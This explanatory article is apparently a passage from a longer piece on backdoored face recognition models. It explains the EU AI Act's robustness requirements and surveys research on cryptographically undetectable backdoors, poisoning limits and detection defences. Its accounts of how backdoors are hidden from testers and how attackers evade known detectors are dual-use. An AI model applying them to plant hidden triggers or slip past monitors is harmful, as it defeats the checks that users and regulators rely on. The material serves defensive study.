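The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The requirement therefore covers poisoned photos and backdoored downloads, but the article doesn't prescribe a detector or a maximum miss rate. It mentions technical redundancy as a way to make systems robust, and a second recognition model could be one example.

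These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them shortly before that date. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names biometrics and migration among the fields concerned. A border agency may have longer for some systems, because AI components of certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

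Annex III, as adopted in 2024, exempts biometric verification from the high-risk category if its sole purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. The bank's comparison of a selfie with an ID photo would probably fall under this exemption, but a system that searches a crowd for people on a watch list would not.

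## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

A backdoor can be made impossible to detect in some kinds of model, provided that the assumptions behind modern cryptography hold. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for testers who examine a model before use. Nobody has proved it for an ordinary face recognition network, and the proof doesn't cover a monitor at the camera that sees the attacker's photo.

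### The detection game

Cryptographers often define security as a game, and undetectability fits the same form. A supplier secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they train a clean model by an agreed method. If it lands tails, they train a backdoored one and keep a secret key, which lets them alter an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The tester receives the model, knows the agreed method and has to say which kind of model it is. The tester's advantage is

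advantage = | P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model) |

A tester who flags 30% of backdoored models and 28% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer. The running time must be limited because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible input.

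### A tester who can only query the model

The black-box result applies to any model and relies on digital signatures. A software company signs its updates with a private key, and your phone checks them with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. A supplier can hide the same kind of check inside a model. If a photo carries a valid signature, encoded in small changes to the image, the check changes the model's answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

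To see the backdoor work, a tester has to find a photo that passes the check, which amounts to forging a signature. If a random photo passes once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester sending a million photos a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to find one. Choosing the photos cleverly wouldn't help if the signature scheme is secure. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a supplier can build the network so that fine-tuning by gradient descent doesn't change it.

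The result doesn't hide the check itself, so someone who can read the network may notice an extra component. A company that downloads the weights therefore has a chance of finding the backdoor, while the bank that sees only a vendor's interface is exposed to this attack.

A one-to-one backdoor puts the tester in a similar position, because only the impostor's face activates it. But a face is hard to keep secret, so anyone with a photo of Bruce Lee and the right checkerboard can activate his backdoor. A signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing many signed photos doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

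### A tester who can read the weights

The white-box result is more surprising but covers far fewer models. It applies to random feature learning, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and only the output layer learns from data. A dishonest supplier uses the agreed data and training algorithm, but replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The supplier can then use that pattern to change an input so that the model's yes-or-no answer flips.

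The proof uses a reduction, showing that any efficient program that could tell the two kinds of model apart could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and encryption designed to withstand such computers depends on them. If they are right, no efficient test can do better than guessing, even with all the weights and training data. This rules out spectral signatures and any efficient detector invented later.

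The result has practical weaknesses, though. The model has only one hidden layer, and the key is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the input, so a defender who obtained one triggered input and its original could recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this model than the supplier's. The backdoor is well hidden but therefore gives its owner no special power. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an attempt to build the backdoor with ordinary software, in which some parts proved harder than the theory suggests.

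### Newer results for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks. Their backdoor makes a network produce nearly the same output for two quite different inputs. This is closer to a false match than a flipped answer is. Without the key, finding such a pair would require solving a hard lattice problem.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the tester's largest possible advantage over guessing is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Compressing a colour face image of 112 by 112 pixels, which has 37,632 numbers, to 512 would give √(512/37,632) = 0.12, so the tester would be right about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

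An ordinary face network, however, doesn't meet the conditions. Its first layer would have to be random and stay frozen, but developers train it. Its later layers would have to roughly preserve distances, but a face network has to map very different photos of one person close together. The attacker also can't choose which two faces to pair, such as Lee and Rowan Atkinson, because the key pairs each photo with the same photo plus a fixed pattern.

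In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to the models that people download. They edit the fully connected layers of a trained image classifier and hide the edits in random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint direction in noisy data when only a few coordinates contribute to it. Many researchers believe that no efficient method can solve Sparse PCA when the signal is weak enough.

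The tests covered three types of network on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and a third trigger search had an average advantage of 0.12 across all nine combinations of network and dataset, while FeatureRE's results on older attacks correspond to an advantage of 0.86 to 0.96.

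FaceNet also ends in a fully connected layer, so a similar attack on face embeddings is conceivable, but Choudhary and colleagues tested only closed-set classifiers of other objects. Their guarantee of undetectability is relative to a clean model with added noise, so a customer who could compare the weights with the original ones would see that somebody had changed them. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

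### Poisoned photos are a different case

None of these theorems shows that the backdoor in an ordinary poisoned face network is undetectable. In each theorem, the supplier controls the network's structure, random numbers or weights, but someone who slips photos into a dataset controls none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning would probably be detectable, because of methods such as spectral signatures.

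Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a poisoner cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too complicated for any efficient program to learn from examples. The attacker has to install the rule through labelled examples, and training is itself an efficient program that learns from examples. Training would therefore fail to learn the rule, and the model would have no backdoor. If training does learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and reconstruct it.

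Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the rule was as hard as solving a lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Reconstructing the rule behind the attack that used 57 poisoned face images might take about 57 photos with the trigger, plus ordinary ones for comparison. An investigator might collect these after a series of attacks, but a customer who has just downloaded a model has none. The theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or compute special training images.

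### What the attacker's own photo gives away

An attacker who uses the backdoor shows the camera a signed photo, so a monitor there can test that photo without forging a signature. A clean second model would give its usual answer to the photo, and its disagreement with the first model would expose the backdoor, however well the supplier had hidden it. This fails only if the second model has the same backdoor.

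Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could detect a backdoor with only one model to examine. In their game, the attacker chooses a clean model and the kind of inputs it receives. One of those inputs is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on nearly everything else. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

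The defender can label a batch of random inputs with the suspect model, train a new model on those labels and check whether both models give the same answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh batches and take a majority vote. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, a batch of 2,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing an affected input, so most of the new models never learn the backdoor.

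The new models also have to learn the normal behaviour from only 2,000 examples. Whether they can depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For the best learning method, the error rate is at most the VC dimension divided by the batch size:

| VC dimension | Highest error rate with batches of 2,000 |
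|---|---|
| **20** | 1% |
| **200** | 10% |
| **2,000** | 100%, so no guarantee |

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor almost every time only if the backdoor affects a share of inputs far smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. For neural networks, this dimension generally grows with the number of weights. FaceNet has about 24 million weights, so as a rough guide the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one photo in 24 million. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, an impostor who came once a year would account for one photo in 3.65 million, which is above that rough limit.

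Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. An efficient defence exists for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which large neural networks can imitate, if the attacker can obfuscate the model (scramble it so that nobody can work out how it operates). This result again rests on cryptographic assumptions.

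Face systems also don't fit the game's assumptions. The game requires a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily, but a real impostor uses their own face and chooses which glasses to wear. The theorems cover yes-or-no outputs, and Christiano and colleagues only suggest how to extend the definition to outputs such as embeddings. An operator could get a yes-or-no output by checking whether the live photo matches the passport, but the trigger still wouldn't be random.

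### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The defender works out the right answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, and never relies on its answer to the suspicious input itself.

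Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 1, but the supplier has planted a wrong one at x = 3, where the model outputs 100 instead of 7. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 2, gets 3 and 5, and extends the line through those points to get 7 at x = 3. They repeat this with other random points and take the median, so a few wrong answers don't change the result. The attacker may choose the suspicious input, but can't know which random points the defender will use.

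This requires strong assumptions, and face embeddings don't meet most of them:

| Assumption | Does a face embedding model meet it? |
|---|---|
| **The right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or another simple rule** | No. Identity isn't a simple formula of pixel values, and an embedding has no single right answer, since two clean models produce different ones. |
| **The defender knows how the inputs are distributed** | No. Nobody has a formula for what face photos look like, and a point on the line between two photos usually isn't a normal photo. |
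| **The model is accurate on ordinary inputs** | Yes, and the defender can check this with test photos. |

The method also magnifies small errors. For linear formulas, the basic version needs a model whose usual error is 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of input values. For the 112 by 112 colour image, 20n is about 750,000.

The 2022 paper proposes the simpler remedy of adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers. This can cancel a trigger that makes only tiny changes, if the defender knows roughly how large they are. Glasses used as a trigger change a large part of the face, and enough noise to hide the glasses would probably hide the face too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt the answers for all inputs close to the chosen one, so that averaging them gives the wrong answer.

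A customer could prevent the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying every step of the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this option, but the supplier would have to do considerably more work than in ordinary training. It also only suits a customer who is buying computing power, because one who is buying expertise has no agreed training method to verify.

### Attackers who know the detector

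A backdoor can evade a particular detector without being provably undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence looks for traces left by existing attacks, and the next attack suppresses those traces. Several results in earlier sections fit this pattern. Cover images hid poisoned data from activation clustering, and attackers who designed their backdoors to evade FeatureRE or DECREE often succeeded.

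Evading the detectors FeatureRE and DECREE made the backdoor less reliable or lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. A detector may therefore still be useful even if an informed attacker can beat it.

It is unclear how often researchers run such tests on face models. Wang, Yao and colleagues did so for Neural Cleanse, and Zehavi and colleagues for their own weight edits. But the model pairing experiments used backdoors made by ordinary poisoning, so their published miss rates don't cover an attacker who tries to keep the two models in agreement.
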